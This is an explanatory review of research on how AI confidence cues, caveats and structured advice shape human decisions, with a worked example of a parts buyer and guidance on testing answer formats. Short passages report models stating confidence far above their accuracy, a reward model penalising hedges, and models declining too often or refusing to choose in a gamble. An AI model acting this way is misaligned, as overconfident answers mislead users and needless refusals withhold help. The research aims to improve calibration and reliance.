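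A list of caveats may work better if it includes next steps. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that picks out the doubtful parts of a long answer, ranks them, and gives a reason for doubt and possible next steps for each. Eighteen people used this tool and, separately, ordinary confidence cues to check answers when they couldn't check everything. With the tool, they checked more efficiently, directed their effort better and found the work less demanding. The study was small and the researchers were testing their own design, but it suggests that "Risk: customs may take longer than five days. Ask the broker by 20 February" would be more useful to the buyer than "Risk: customs, 30%".

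### Do people prefer confident answers?

In the survey part of *When Should I Trust This?*, 79% of 1,000 American AI users said that knowing when an AI is unsure was important for health questions. But asking the AI for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways they checked its answers. Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence", yet in the experiment, percentages received the lowest trust ratings of all the indicators.

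Developers who choose the wording users trust and like most could reject wording that helps people answer accurately. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who saw first-person hedges gave the most accurate answers of the groups with AI but were the least inclined to use it again.

Something similar may happen when developers train models on human ratings. Zhou and colleagues examined public datasets in which people had chosen the better of two replies. Hedges appeared in 5.0% of the rejected replies and 4.5% of the chosen ones. The difference is small, and the hedged replies may have been worse in other ways. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected replies, so raters seem to have disliked doubt without particularly wanting confidence.

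A reward model trained on such choices showed a much stronger pattern. When Zhou and colleagues gave it only the opening words of replies about capital cities, its average score was 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for confident ones and −1.86 for hedged ones. The openings contained no answers, so accuracy can't explain the difference. A model that learns from those scores will tend to make plain statements, which readers take as certain.

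### Learning from the AI's mistakes

Readers can learn how to interpret an AI's hedges if they find out whether its answers were right. In another of Zhou and colleagues' tests, people played 50 rounds in which they decided whether to rely on an AI and then saw whether that was the right choice. One group's AI was confident when right and hedged when wrong. After about 20 rounds, this group relied on 99% of the AI's confident answers and about 1% of its hedged ones.

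Early mistakes had lasting effects, but only when the AI was too confident. For a second group, the AI gave five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds, and people made the right choice in only 86% of the later rounds, even though the AI's wording was by then reliable. For a third group, the AI hedged five right answers instead, and people made the right choice in 98% of the later rounds. Each group had only 25 people. Similarly, in the screenshot experiment, trust dropped especially sharply when a wrong answer had come with high confidence. Readers will probably keep listening to an underconfident model longer than to an overconfident one.

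Without feedback, people may not learn even from mistakes they notice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), some people used an assistant that made false claims, and others used a helpful one that made true claims. The false claims were less persuasive than the true ones. But if nobody confirmed that the claims were false, people who had heard them trusted the assistant just as much in the final round as people who had heard true ones.

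The buyer will find out whether each part arrives on time, but she won't automatically learn whether customs was slow or whether a strike the model mentioned was ever close to happening. To learn how seriously to take those caveats, she would have to ask the supplier after every delivery what happened, even when the part arrived on time.

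## Whether structured advice leads to better decisions

In the earlier example, a late delivery would cost the buyer $10,000, so she should order a $2,000 backup if the chance of a late delivery is above 20%. A list of risks improves her decision only if it moves her estimate of that chance across 20% in the right direction. If it raises her estimate from 5% to 15%, she still doesn't order the backup, even if 15% is closer to the truth. If it raises her estimate from 15% to 25%, she orders the backup. If the true chance is 28%, that saves her an average of 0.28 × $10,000 − $2,000 = $800.

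Much of the older research had people write such lists themselves and measured how confident they were afterwards. Newer experiments give people advice from an AI and measure what they decide.

### Reasons against one's own answer

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, suspected that people are overconfident because they look for evidence that supports the answer they have chosen and disregard the rest. In their first experiment, people listed reasons for and against each of two possible answers before choosing one. This brought their confidence closer to their accuracy. In a second experiment, people chose an answer first and then wrote a reason for it, a reason against it, or both. Writing a reason against the answer improved calibration, but writing a reason for it didn't, presumably because people had already thought of reasons for their answer.

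This exercise takes the buyer a minute. She might write, "Last March, this supplier's shipment sat in customs for nine days," a detail that a model's answer couldn't have included without access to her records.

Asking for too many reasons can have the opposite effect. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, had people list either two or ten ways in which a past event could have turned out differently. Those who struggled to list ten saw the actual outcome as more inevitable, apparently because they took the difficulty as a sign that there were few alternatives. A buyer who tries to list ten risks and gets stuck after three might likewise conclude that the delivery is safe.

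### Premortems by people

In a premortem, people imagine that a plan has already failed and write down why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method in a 2007 article, where he wrote that this kind of imagining makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. The 1989 study behind this figure counted reasons but didn't assess their quality, according to *The premortem*, an online overview of the evidence.

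The same overview describes an experiment by Veinott and colleagues (2010), in which 178 students assessed a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. When the students then suggested solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group. These results don't show that the lower confidence after a premortem was more accurate.

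Two other studies looked at what people produced or did. In the first, which *The premortem* also describes, Gallop and Bischoff (2016) gave small teams, made up of 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan for adding a new fuse to a torpedo. Experts then rated the risks for creativity and plausibility. Premortem teams found significantly more good risks than brainstorming teams. They were also better at naming the unexpected problems that had occurred in the real project behind the exercise, a measure much like the coverage test for a model's list.

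In the second study, part of the thesis *Improving Planning*, 52 army cadets worked in teams on six field exercises, using a premortem for half and a standard military review for the rest. With the premortem, teams committed fewer fouls and were less likely to fixate on one approach, and they took no longer to plan or carry out the task. The advantage over other ways of imagining failure is less clear. In a later experiment with 72 people, a premortem produced about as many reasons and solutions as asking for the worst-case scenario, but in another, with 82 people, it produced more reasons.

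People may also blame the wrong things when they imagine failure. In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer ran three preregistered studies and a pilot with 2,345 people, who predicted basketball playoffs, managed fantasy football predictions, set health goals or solved anagrams. Those who imagined failing became less confident, especially compared with those who imagined succeeding. But they tended to attribute the imagined failure to the weather or bad luck rather than to their own skill or effort. They were also no more likely to try to improve their results, such as by researching or updating a prediction.

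Outside causes are a smaller problem for the buyer, because a backup order protects her against a strike as well as against her own mistakes. She might still overlook that she sent the supplier the wrong drawing. The lack of any effect on action is more worrying, because she can write a good list of risks, feel less confident, and still not call the customs broker.

### Giving every outcome a probability

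If considering one reason against an answer helps, considering all the alternatives might help more. Hu and Simmons expected this approach to reduce overconfidence. *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?* reports ten preregistered studies in which people predicted sports scores or other people's preferences. Some also divided 100% among all the possible ranges of outcomes, such as "80–89 points" and "90–99 points". Everyone then estimated the chance that their original prediction was right or nearly right.

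People were overconfident to begin with. In one study, they gave their predictions of football scores a 60.5% chance of being within five points, but only 37.7% were. Assigning probabilities to every outcome usually made this worse. The table shows how three exercises changed people's estimates of the chance that they were right, in percentage points, compared with doing no exercise:

| Exercise | Study 8 | Study 9 | Study 10 |
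|---|---|---|---|
| Mark which outcomes are possible | −1.8 | +2.7 | +1.7 |
| Give every outcome a probability | +2.3 | +5.4 | +5.2 |
| Mark, then give probabilities | – | +5.3 | +4.7 |

Only the four increases of more than four points were statistically significant. Marking the possible outcomes slightly lowered confidence on a separate nine-point rating in study 8, but not in the next two studies. Asking for a second and third best guess didn't help either, and raised confidence ratings in both studies that used it.

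People seem to have persuaded themselves that their first guesses were good by assigning probabilities that supported them. For example, one participant predicted that 25% of people would choose an option, then put most of the probability between 21% and 40%. In follow-up studies, people who became more confident often said the exercise had made the alternatives look implausible. Many who became less confident said it had shown them outcomes they hadn't considered.

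This looks like the opposite of what happens with models, which are often better calibrated when they list every answer, but the model studies scored the probabilities in those lists. By a similar measure, people improve too, because the ranges implied by their probabilities are usually wider than the ranges they give when asked directly. Hu and Simmons think the wider ranges are at least partly an artefact of the task. In two studies, more than 60% of the people who did both exercises gave some probability to outcomes they had just not marked as possible.

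If the buyer fills in probabilities for "by 1 March", "2 to 8 March" and "after 8 March", her figures may be sensible even as she becomes more confident in her first guess. She should base the decision on the written figures.

### One recommendation or several options

In the sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, professionals received the alternatives ready-made. The advice came from a system that predicts mortality from the records of similar patients, not from a language model. Each physician saw one type of advice and also decided one case unaided. The last column shows how often they would have chosen an optimal treatment by always following the advice:

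| What physicians saw | Optimal choices | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| No AI advice | 47.1% | – |

Only the difference between giving a single recommendation and listing options to avoid was statistically significant (p = 0.002). It was barely significant (p = 0.049) in the analysis the researchers had specified in advance, which used the expert panel's full seven-point ratings. The single recommendation's lead over no advice could be due to chance (p = 0.077), although it was significant in a supplementary analysis that accepted any good enough treatment and adjusted for the quality of the advice.

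To see how physicians improved on weak recommendations, the researchers placed the treatments on a grid, with the amount of fluid along one side and the use of drugs that raise blood pressure along the other. Physicians chose the exact treatment recommended in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% without advice, and this increase was about as large for poor advice as for good. They chose a neighbouring treatment, one step from the recommended one on the grid, less often when the advice was good (21.3%, compared with 48.7% without advice) and more often when it was poor (38.8%, compared with 25.5%).

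When the advice was poor, those neighbouring treatments were far more likely to be optimal than more distant ones. For example, one patient had pneumonia and falling blood pressure. Physicians who saw a recommendation were 18 points more likely than unaided ones to add a blood pressure drug and give no fluid, which was close but not identical to the AI's plan. The researchers added this analysis after collecting the data to explain the main result, so it needs confirming in a new experiment.

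Physicians given a list of options to consider didn't adjust their decisions as selectively as those given a single recommendation. When the options were poor, unaided physicians chose one of them 1.8% of the time, compared with 17.8% for physicians who saw the list. Physicians given options still did better than their advice by about 17 points, compared with 25 for those given a single recommendation, so the advantage of a single recommendation is a matter of degree.

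The AI's list of options to avoid was the closest thing to a list of risks, and in half of the cases it included a good treatment. In those cases, physicians chose the listed treatments 4.1% of the time with the warning and 15.5% of the time without it. An unjustified warning can therefore do harm. An invented risk, such as the export licence in the earlier example, could likewise lead the buyer to drop a good supplier.

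A few physicians said the AI had made them think harder about the patient, and most of those few had seen a single recommendation. One definite proposal may be easier to argue with than three. A bare "Yes" might prompt the buyer to ask about customs, while a list that already mentions customs might not. But this is a guess about a buyer based on how specialists behaved. Most of these physicians rated themselves as experts in treating sepsis, and someone who knows little about shipping can't correct a weak recommendation in the same way.

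### A list of diagnoses or one line of reasoning

An experiment with a language model also found no clear benefit from a list of alternatives. In Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology*, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and one or more scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's answer in one of three formats:

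| What radiologists saw | Average length | AI's own accuracy | Gain over no AI | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 63 words | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses, most likely first | 209 words | 65% (first diagnosis) | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 189 words | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

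The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation, as well as the diagnosis, was right. Only the step-by-step format was significantly better than no AI. It also beat the single diagnosis by 7.2 points (p = 0.040) and the list by 9.7 points (p = 0.004). This format is long, but it still gives a single answer with an explanation.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because each format came from a different prompt and the AI's answers differed. The AI got 16 cases right with step-by-step reasoning, 15 with a single diagnosis and 13 with a list of diagnoses, counting only the first. The step-by-step format kept its advantage when the researchers adjusted statistically for these differences. But the advantage disappeared when they looked only at cases that all three formats got right or all three got wrong. Radiologists got 94.0% of those cases right with step-by-step reasoning,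 95.8% with the list, 89.6% with one diagnosis and 77.6% without AI. As Spitzer and colleagues note, this check also excludes the cases where the format could have mattered most.

They suggest that seeing the reasoning helps physicians spot the AI's mistakes, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a single diagnosis with hardly any explanation. They seem to have done better than that group partly because they had more correct diagnoses to follow, and partly because they followed them slightly more often.

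GPT-4's accuracy doesn't easily explain why the list failed. The list included the right diagnosis in 16 of the 20 cases, as often as the step-by-step format got it right, but radiologists often stayed with the first diagnosis when it was wrong. GPT-4 made its mistakes on different cases in each format, so some of the gap in the last column may exist because one format's mistakes were more convincing. Drawing on older research into how people judge whether a list of causes is complete, Spitzer and colleagues also suggest that five named diagnoses can look like all the possibilities, so physicians stop looking for a sixth.

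### Questions about a plan's assumptions

A model can also make its reader do some of the work. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising product reviews or reorganising the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the plans contained a deliberate mistake, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. Before giving their final feedback, people did one of the following:

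- **Assumptions:** pick a step in the plan and say what the AI had assumed, by choosing from suggestions or writing their own.
- **What if:** pick the most important step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed.
- **Both exercises**, in that order.
- **Neither**, as a control.

The assumptions group accepted the fewest flawed drafts and the what-if group accepted the most. This was the only significant difference in overreliance between any two groups (p = 0.008), and it was fairly small (Cramér's V = 0.19, on a scale from 0 to 1). The assumptions group didn't do significantly better than people who did no exercise, so it isn't clear that questions about assumptions reduce overreliance, and the difference may instead exist because the what-if question increased it.

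Ghosh and colleagues also report an opposite result from the same data. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, they found that the assumptions exercise roughly halved the odds of accurate feedback compared with no exercise (odds ratio 0.45, p = 0.002). In the same analysis, people did better on tasks that contained mistakes, although they did worse in the raw results. Both reversals would make sense if the analysis had accidentally counted wrong answers as right ones, but until someone resolves the conflict, these data are weak evidence for the exercise.

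People didn't rate the exercise that worked best as the most helpful. They found doing both exercises significantly more helpful than doing either alone, although the combination didn't significantly reduce overreliance. They also found the assumptions exercise significantly less demanding than the combination.

Interviews with 12 other people show how the exercise can help. One participant had skimmed a draft and didn't know how to start checking it. When asked about assumptions, the participant went back to a step in the plan and noticed that the AI seemed to assume access to information nobody had given it. The buyer could likewise ask what "Yes, 90%" assumes. If the model must have assumed the part ships by air, and she knows it ships by sea, she has found a mistake without knowing anything about forecasting.

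### Clarifying questions can make people less careful

Involving readers doesn't always make them more critical. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested assistants that ask about a user's preferences before giving advice. Each of 180 people worked through three everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or an apartment, and half of them first answered two questions from the assistant. One of the three recommendations met all the stated requirements, and the other two each broke one.

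In one scenario, the user needed a smart lock installed within a week. The assistant asked whether they wanted to install it themselves. A flawed recommendation fit the user's answer but was for a lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading the advice | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted sound advice unchanged | 61% | 76% |
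| Accepted flawed advice unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Named the flaw | 38% | 30% |

All the differences were significant except the last. People were most likely to miss flaws in the matters they had just discussed. Among those who answered questions, 60% accepted the advice when the flaw concerned one of those matters and 43% when it concerned something else. Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question makes the matter feel settled. People may also have looked less closely because the advice matched their stated preference, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

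Whether the extra acceptance does harm depends on how often the advice is sound. If r is the share of sound recommendations, the share that people rightly accept or rightly query changes by the following number of percentage points:

change = 15 × r − 13 × (1 − r)

This is negative in the experiment, where r was one third, and positive when r is above about 46%. The formula slightly understates how well people did without questions, because some of them changed sound advice just to suit their tastes. With a good assistant, clarifying questions therefore probably help on average, while making the remaining mistakes harder to catch.

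The buyer should still answer if the model asks whether she needs the part at the port or at her factory, but she should then check the delivery forecast at least as carefully as before.

### Does writing the list matter more than reading it?

Results generally look better in studies where people wrote their own reasons than in studies where they read a list. This may be because people have to think to write, while they can read a list without taking much of it in. The sepsis results fit this explanation, since physicians improved on a single recommendation by working out their own version, but tended to pick from the list when given several options. The radiologists who stayed with the first of five diagnoses fit it too.

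Hu and Simmons' participants produced their own probabilities and became more overconfident. Gandhi and colleagues' participants wrote their own reasons for failure and took no more action than the other participants. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, the most successful group could choose from assumptions that an AI had written.

Advice from a language model can improve people's forecasts even when the model is overconfident. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues had 991 people forecast the answers to six questions with a language model's help. One version of the model followed the careful habits of superforecasters, while another was deliberately overconfident and ignored how often similar events had happened. Both groups were 24% to 28% more accurate than people who had a weaker model that gave no numerical forecasts. Without one unusual question, the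 careful assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%, so careful advice may have had an edge. However, people could question either assistant rather than just read its advice, and the assistants differed in more than whether they stated risks.

The writing and reading studies may also have found different results because they measured different things. Most of the writing studies measured confidence, which is easy to lower, while the reading studies measured whether people reached the right answer, which is much harder to improve. None of these experiments had some people write a list of risks while others read the same list and faced the same decision, so none directly tests whether writing the list helps more than reading it.

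The results seem to depend more on what the list makes people think about than on how much effort it takes. In Koriat and colleagues' second experiment, people wrote a reason either for or against their answer. Both groups did the same amount of writing, but only writing a reason against the answer helped. Giving probabilities to unlikely outcomes, or telling an assistant which kind of lock you prefer, takes some effort but doesn't give you a reason to think the answer is wrong. If so, reading a list could work as well as writing one, provided the list included a plausible problem that the reader had missed. But people also act on plausible problems that aren't real, as they did with the warnings in the sepsis experiment.

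The buyer and the model may each miss reasons that the other would list. The buyer knows about last March's customs delay, while the model may know about a new import rule she has never heard of. The order in which she consults them may also matter. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved physicians' diagnoses when they saw them before forming their own ideas, but made little difference afterwards. The buyer may pay too little attention to the model's list if she has already written her own, but reading the model's first may keep her from looking beyond it. As an untested compromise, she could write down one reason for doubt before opening the model's reply, then note which item on either list, if true, would make her order the backup.

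## How to run a fair comparison of the two formats

If the buyer's firm wants one format for everyone who orders parts, it may want to run its own test, because published experiments used other questions and readers. Past deliveries make good test questions, as long as participants didn't handle them and don't know how they turned out.

### Five versions of the answer

The firm randomly assigns people to one of five groups, or "arms", each of which sees a different version:

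| Arm | What people see |
|---|---|
| Single answer | Yes. |
| Raw confidence | Yes, 90%. |
| Recalibrated confidence | Yes, 72%. |
| Structured answer | Yes, 72%. Assumption: customs clears the shipment within five days. Risk: dockworkers may strike before 1 March. |
| Generic caveats | Yes, 72%. Assumption: business conditions remain normal until the delivery. Risk: unforeseen events may delay the part. |

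The last two arms are the same length and have the same recalibrated number as the third. Everyone should know that 72% is the overall probability and already allows for slow customs. Each comparison then answers a different question:

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Raw confidence and single answer | Showing a number |
| Recalibrated and raw confidence | Correcting the number |
| Generic caveats and recalibrated confidence | Extra length and a cautious tone |
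| Structured answer and generic caveats | The content of the list |
| Structured answer and recalibrated confidence | Everything the list adds to a good number |

The last comparison matters most to the firm, because a recalibrated number is easy to produce and may be all it needs. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of recalibration alone in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*. They kept a small model's answers fixed and showed only those with confidence above a threshold *t*. A right answer earned 1 − *t* points, a wrong one lost *t*, and a withheld one scored zero. On trivia questions, the average score was −0.075 with raw confidence and +0.024 with recalibrated confidence. Applying the same correction to a second set of questions raised the score from −0.229 to −0.031, which was still worse than withholding every answer. The firm should therefore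 fit its recalibration formula to its own deliveries.

### Fixed answers and free answers

The firm needs to run the test in two ways. In the fixed version, every arm gives the same forecast, and the model writes its list of assumptions and risks afterwards without changing the answer. Any difference between arms then comes from how people use what they read. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) used this approach, varying the style while keeping the facts, figures and recommendation the same.

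In the free version, each format has its own prompt, and writing the list may change the forecast. This version shows what the firm would get by changing formats. It needs a separate recalibration formula for each format, because asking for risks can change the confidence the model states.

A fair comparison needs both versions. If the structured answer improves decisions by six points in the free version but only one in the fixed version, most of the gain probably comes from a better forecast. The firm could then have the model list risks privately and show buyers only the result. If the gain is six points in the fixed version and zero in the free one, the list helps readers but writing it makes the forecast worse. The model should then answer first and write the list in a separate call.

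A firm can also vary the advice and its presentation in one experiment. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) recommended one of two pension portfolios to people, one more aggressive than the other, with or without a short rationale. Because the rationale changed only the presentation, the researchers could separate its effect from the effect of the advice.

### What to measure

The firm can test the model before involving any readers. For each format, it should report accuracy, calibration and discrimination on the same deliveries.

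For readers, it should record four things:

- **Belief:** the probability they give to delivery by 1 March.
- **Decision:** whether they order a backup.
- **Checking:** whether they look up the customs schedule, which the test has to make available.
- **Time:** how long each decision takes.

The firm has to define a good decision in advance. Ordering a backup can be sensible even if the part then arrives on time, so the outcome of one delivery is weak evidence of whether the decision was good. The sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues used ratings from five specialists who hadn't seen the AI's advice. Here, experienced buyers who haven't seen the AI's answers could provide the ratings.

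All the reader results should be split by whether the AI was right or wrong. It also helps to know what people would have decided alone, since someone who agrees with the AI may have been going to say "yes" anyway. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies, and 20 of them had people decide once before seeing the advice and again afterwards. This gives two useful figures:

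- When the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, how often did they switch to the right decision?
- When the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, how often did they stick with their decision?

Deciding before seeing the AI's answer also makes people think harder. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had people decide first partly for that reason, and argue that showing advice immediately can exaggerate overreliance. But if the firm's buyers normally read the AI's answer first, they should do so in the test too. The firm can then measure unaided decisions by giving each person one randomly chosen case without AI, as in the sepsis experiment.

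### How many people to recruit

Suppose 50% of decisions are good with the recalibrated number, and the firm wants to detect a rise to 56% with the structured answer. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. The number of independent decisions it needs in each arm is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.50 × 0.50 + 0.56 × 0.44] ÷ 0.06² ≈ 1,080

If each person makes six decisions, those decisions aren't independent, because a careful person tends to be careful every time. With a correlation of 0.1 between one person's decisions, the firm has to multiply by:

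1 + (6 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.5

That makes 1,620 decisions per arm, which requires 270 people per arm, or 1,350 across all five arms. A correlation of 0.4 would raise the requirement to 540 people per arm. Sivaraman and colleagues allowed for correlations from 0.1 to 0.4 when they planned their study.

Most studies are much smaller. The average in Raees and Papangelis' review was about 309 people. A study of that size, with five arms, six decisions per person and a correlation of 0.1, could reliably detect only a difference of about 12 points or more. A smaller study that finds "no significant difference" may easily have missed a useful improvement.

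Few firms have 1,350 buyers. A smaller firm could compare just two formats and have each buyer use both. Differences between careful and careless buyers would then largely cancel out, and about 49 buyers making 20 decisions with each format would be enough if the format helps everyone about equally. But seeing a list of risks for one delivery may make buyers think of similar risks for the next, even when they aren't shown a list.

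The firm should also name its main comparison before it starts. If all five comparisons count equally, a standard correction lowers the significance threshold from 5% to 1%, and the firm needs about 400 people per arm instead of 270. It should draw the deliveries from a large pool, because a result based on the same six might not hold for others.

### Common mistakes

**Counting lower trust as success.** As with the medical hedges, a format that makes people more cautious can do harm if the AI is usually right. Bo and colleagues had 400 people answer logic questions and estimate the number of beans in a jar. Disclaimers, highlighted uncertain words and hints in place of direct answers could reduce overreliance, but they generally also reduced useful reliance. Only the disclaimer improved people's ability to tell when to rely on the AI, and only on the logic questions.

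**Including too few cases where the AI is wrong.** The calculation above covers all decisions together. Detecting the same six-point rise only among cases where the AI is wrong takes more people:

| Wrong AI answers among each person's six cases | People per arm |
|---|---|
| 3 | 430 |
| 2 | 590 |
| 1 | 1,080 |

The firm can include more wrong answers than the AI normally gives. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) did this by giving students eight AI writing suggestions, four sound and four flawed. The firm must then weight the results to match the AI's normal accuracy, or it will overstate the value of caution.

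Almost anything that lowers confidence makes an overconfident model look better calibrated, so the firm should include at least one model that isn't overconfident and repeat the test when it changes models.

A long answer can make people more confident than a short one simply because of its length, so the test needs the generic caveats. The confidence should also appear in the same place in every arm.

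### When to act, check or decline

The best format depends partly on how confident the buyer has to be before she acts. As before, she should order a backup if the chance of a late delivery is above 20%, so she needs at least 80% confidence in a "yes". That threshold depends on λ, the cost of a mistake divided by the gain from a right answer. Here a wrong "yes" costs an extra $8,000 and a right one saves $2,000, so λ is 4 and the threshold is:

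λ ÷ (1 + λ) = 4 ÷ 5 = 80%

The same formula works in other fields. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) suggests λ = 100 for medical diagnosis, which gives a threshold of 99%, and λ = 1 for homework help, which gives a threshold of 50%.

At 72%, the buyer shouldn't rely on the "yes". But she can also call the customs broker before deciding. As before, customs has a 70% chance of clearing the shipment in time. The part then has a 90% chance of arriving on time, compared with 30% if customs is slow. Suppose the call costs $100 of her time and gives a reliable answer while she can still order a backup:

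| What she does | Working | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the "yes" | 0.28 × $10,000 | $2,800 |
| Decline to rely on it and order a backup | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Check customs, and order a backup only if it will be slow | $100 + 0.7 × (0.1 × $10,000) + 0.3 × $2,000 | $1,400 |

Checking is cheapest, and would be worthwhile even if the call cost almost $700. For other shipments, the chance of customs clearing in time may be higher or lower. If the 90% and 30% stay the same, the rule is:

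- **Above about 89% overall:** act on the "yes".
- **Between 36% and 89%:** call the broker.
- **Below 36%:** order the backup without calling.

Being able to check first raises the confidence the buyer needs to act immediately from 80% to 89%. She can work out these thresholds only if the answer names the assumption and gives a probability for each case. If the answer gives only "72%", she would order a backup, which costs $600 more on average than checking first.

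### Can the model apply the threshold itself?

The firm could instead tell the model the penalty for mistakes and let it decline to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling the model, with each question, to answer only if its confidence is above *t*, and that a mistake loses *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points. If *t* is the buyer's 80%, the penalty is 4 points. A prompt can also give points for declining. *I-CALM* (2026) offers 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for declining, so answering has the higher expected score only when the model's chance of being right is above 70%.

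Many models have ignored such instructions. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), ten models were told they would lose between 0.1 and 100 points for a mistake. They almost never declined to answer, even at the highest penalties. When the researchers applied the threshold themselves, using each model's stated confidence, every model scored better on hard exam questions. But all ten still did worse than if they had declined every question. Their stated confidence was much too high, so it needs recalibrating even when researchers enforce the threshold.

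Models seem to have difficulty when a task combines several steps. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) told six models that right answers would earn nothing and wrong ones would lose a point, so the best strategy was always to refuse. On graduate-level science questions, the models refused only 6% to 42% of the time. When they faced the same odds in a simple gamble with no question to answer, they refused 93% to 99% of the time.

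Splitting the task into three calls helped. The model answered in the first, stated its confidence in the second, and worked out whether answering was worthwhile in the third. When the penalty for a wrong answer was eight times the reward for a right one, the split raised the average score on the science questions from −3.47 to −1.31. Putting the three steps in a single prompt hardly helped. When the penalty was small, the models did better without the option to refuse, because they kept declining questions on which even random guessing would have raised their score on average.

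Newer models handle the gambling step well, though not all in the same way. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a sure number of tokens and a 50% chance of 20 tokens. The answers from GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 barely changed when the researchers reworded the choice. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious and more sensitive to the presentation, and Claude Opus 5.5 often refused to choose. These gambles had known odds, so they don't test whether a model can judge its own chance of being right.

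Models can also respond to a threshold without following it accurately. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* that GPT-4o declined more often as the required confidence rose, but was far too cautious. When the instructions required only 46% confidence, it was as likely to decline as to answer even when it was 80% confident. The same prompt had so little effect on Gemma 3 27B that the researchers had to reword it.

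Training can make models more responsive to a stated confidence target. He, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* why an earlier attempt failed. The training method compared several replies to the same question and divided the differences in reward by their spread. If the replies were all either wrong or "I don't know", the division cancelled out the size of the penalty, so a penalty of 9 had the same effect on the model as a penalty of 1. After they removed the division and limited the largest penalties, a small model declined to answer 19% of questions at a 10% target and 49% at a 90% target. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target.

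Wagner's results suggest that a confidence threshold won't reliably catch questions with false premises, so the firm should have the model check for those separately.

For now, it is safer for the firm to apply the threshold itself, using recalibrated confidence, than to leave it to the model.

### Choosing a format

Until the firm has its own results, the following choices seem reasonable:

| Situation | Format |
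|---|---|
| Mistakes are cheap, or there is no time to read | Single answer, with no option for the model to decline |
| Mistakes are costly, but nobody can check the assumptions in time | Single answer with recalibrated confidence |
| Mistakes are costly, and the reader can check an assumption before deciding | Structured answer with the few assumptions that could change the decision |
| Confidence is below the threshold, and there is nothing to check | No recommendation; use the safe option or ask a specialist |

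Expertise matters too. The sepsis specialists did best with a single recommendation, which they could improve themselves. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest showing the most direct advice first and letting people open further options if they want. This would suit an experienced buyer, but a new buyer may need to see right away whom to call.

People who consider themselves experts may also be more willing to accept advice from an AI that doesn't always give it. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people made eight financial decisions. For some of them, the AI gave no advice on two of the first six. Everyone got advice on the last two. Self-described experts accepted that advice 53.3% of the time if the AI had sometimes withheld advice earlier, and 38.2% if it had always advised. Everyone else accepted it 68.1% of the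 time if the AI had sometimes withheld advice and 73.4% if it hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance. All the advice was good, so the study doesn't show whether self-described experts would also accept bad advice more often.

The buyer faces a costly decision, but she has a few weeks to make it and a broker she can call, so a structured answer suits her. It could read: "Yes, with 72% probability. That rises to 90% if customs clears the shipment within five days and falls to 30% if it doesn't. Ask the broker by 20 February." If she can't reach the broker by then, she should order the backup.
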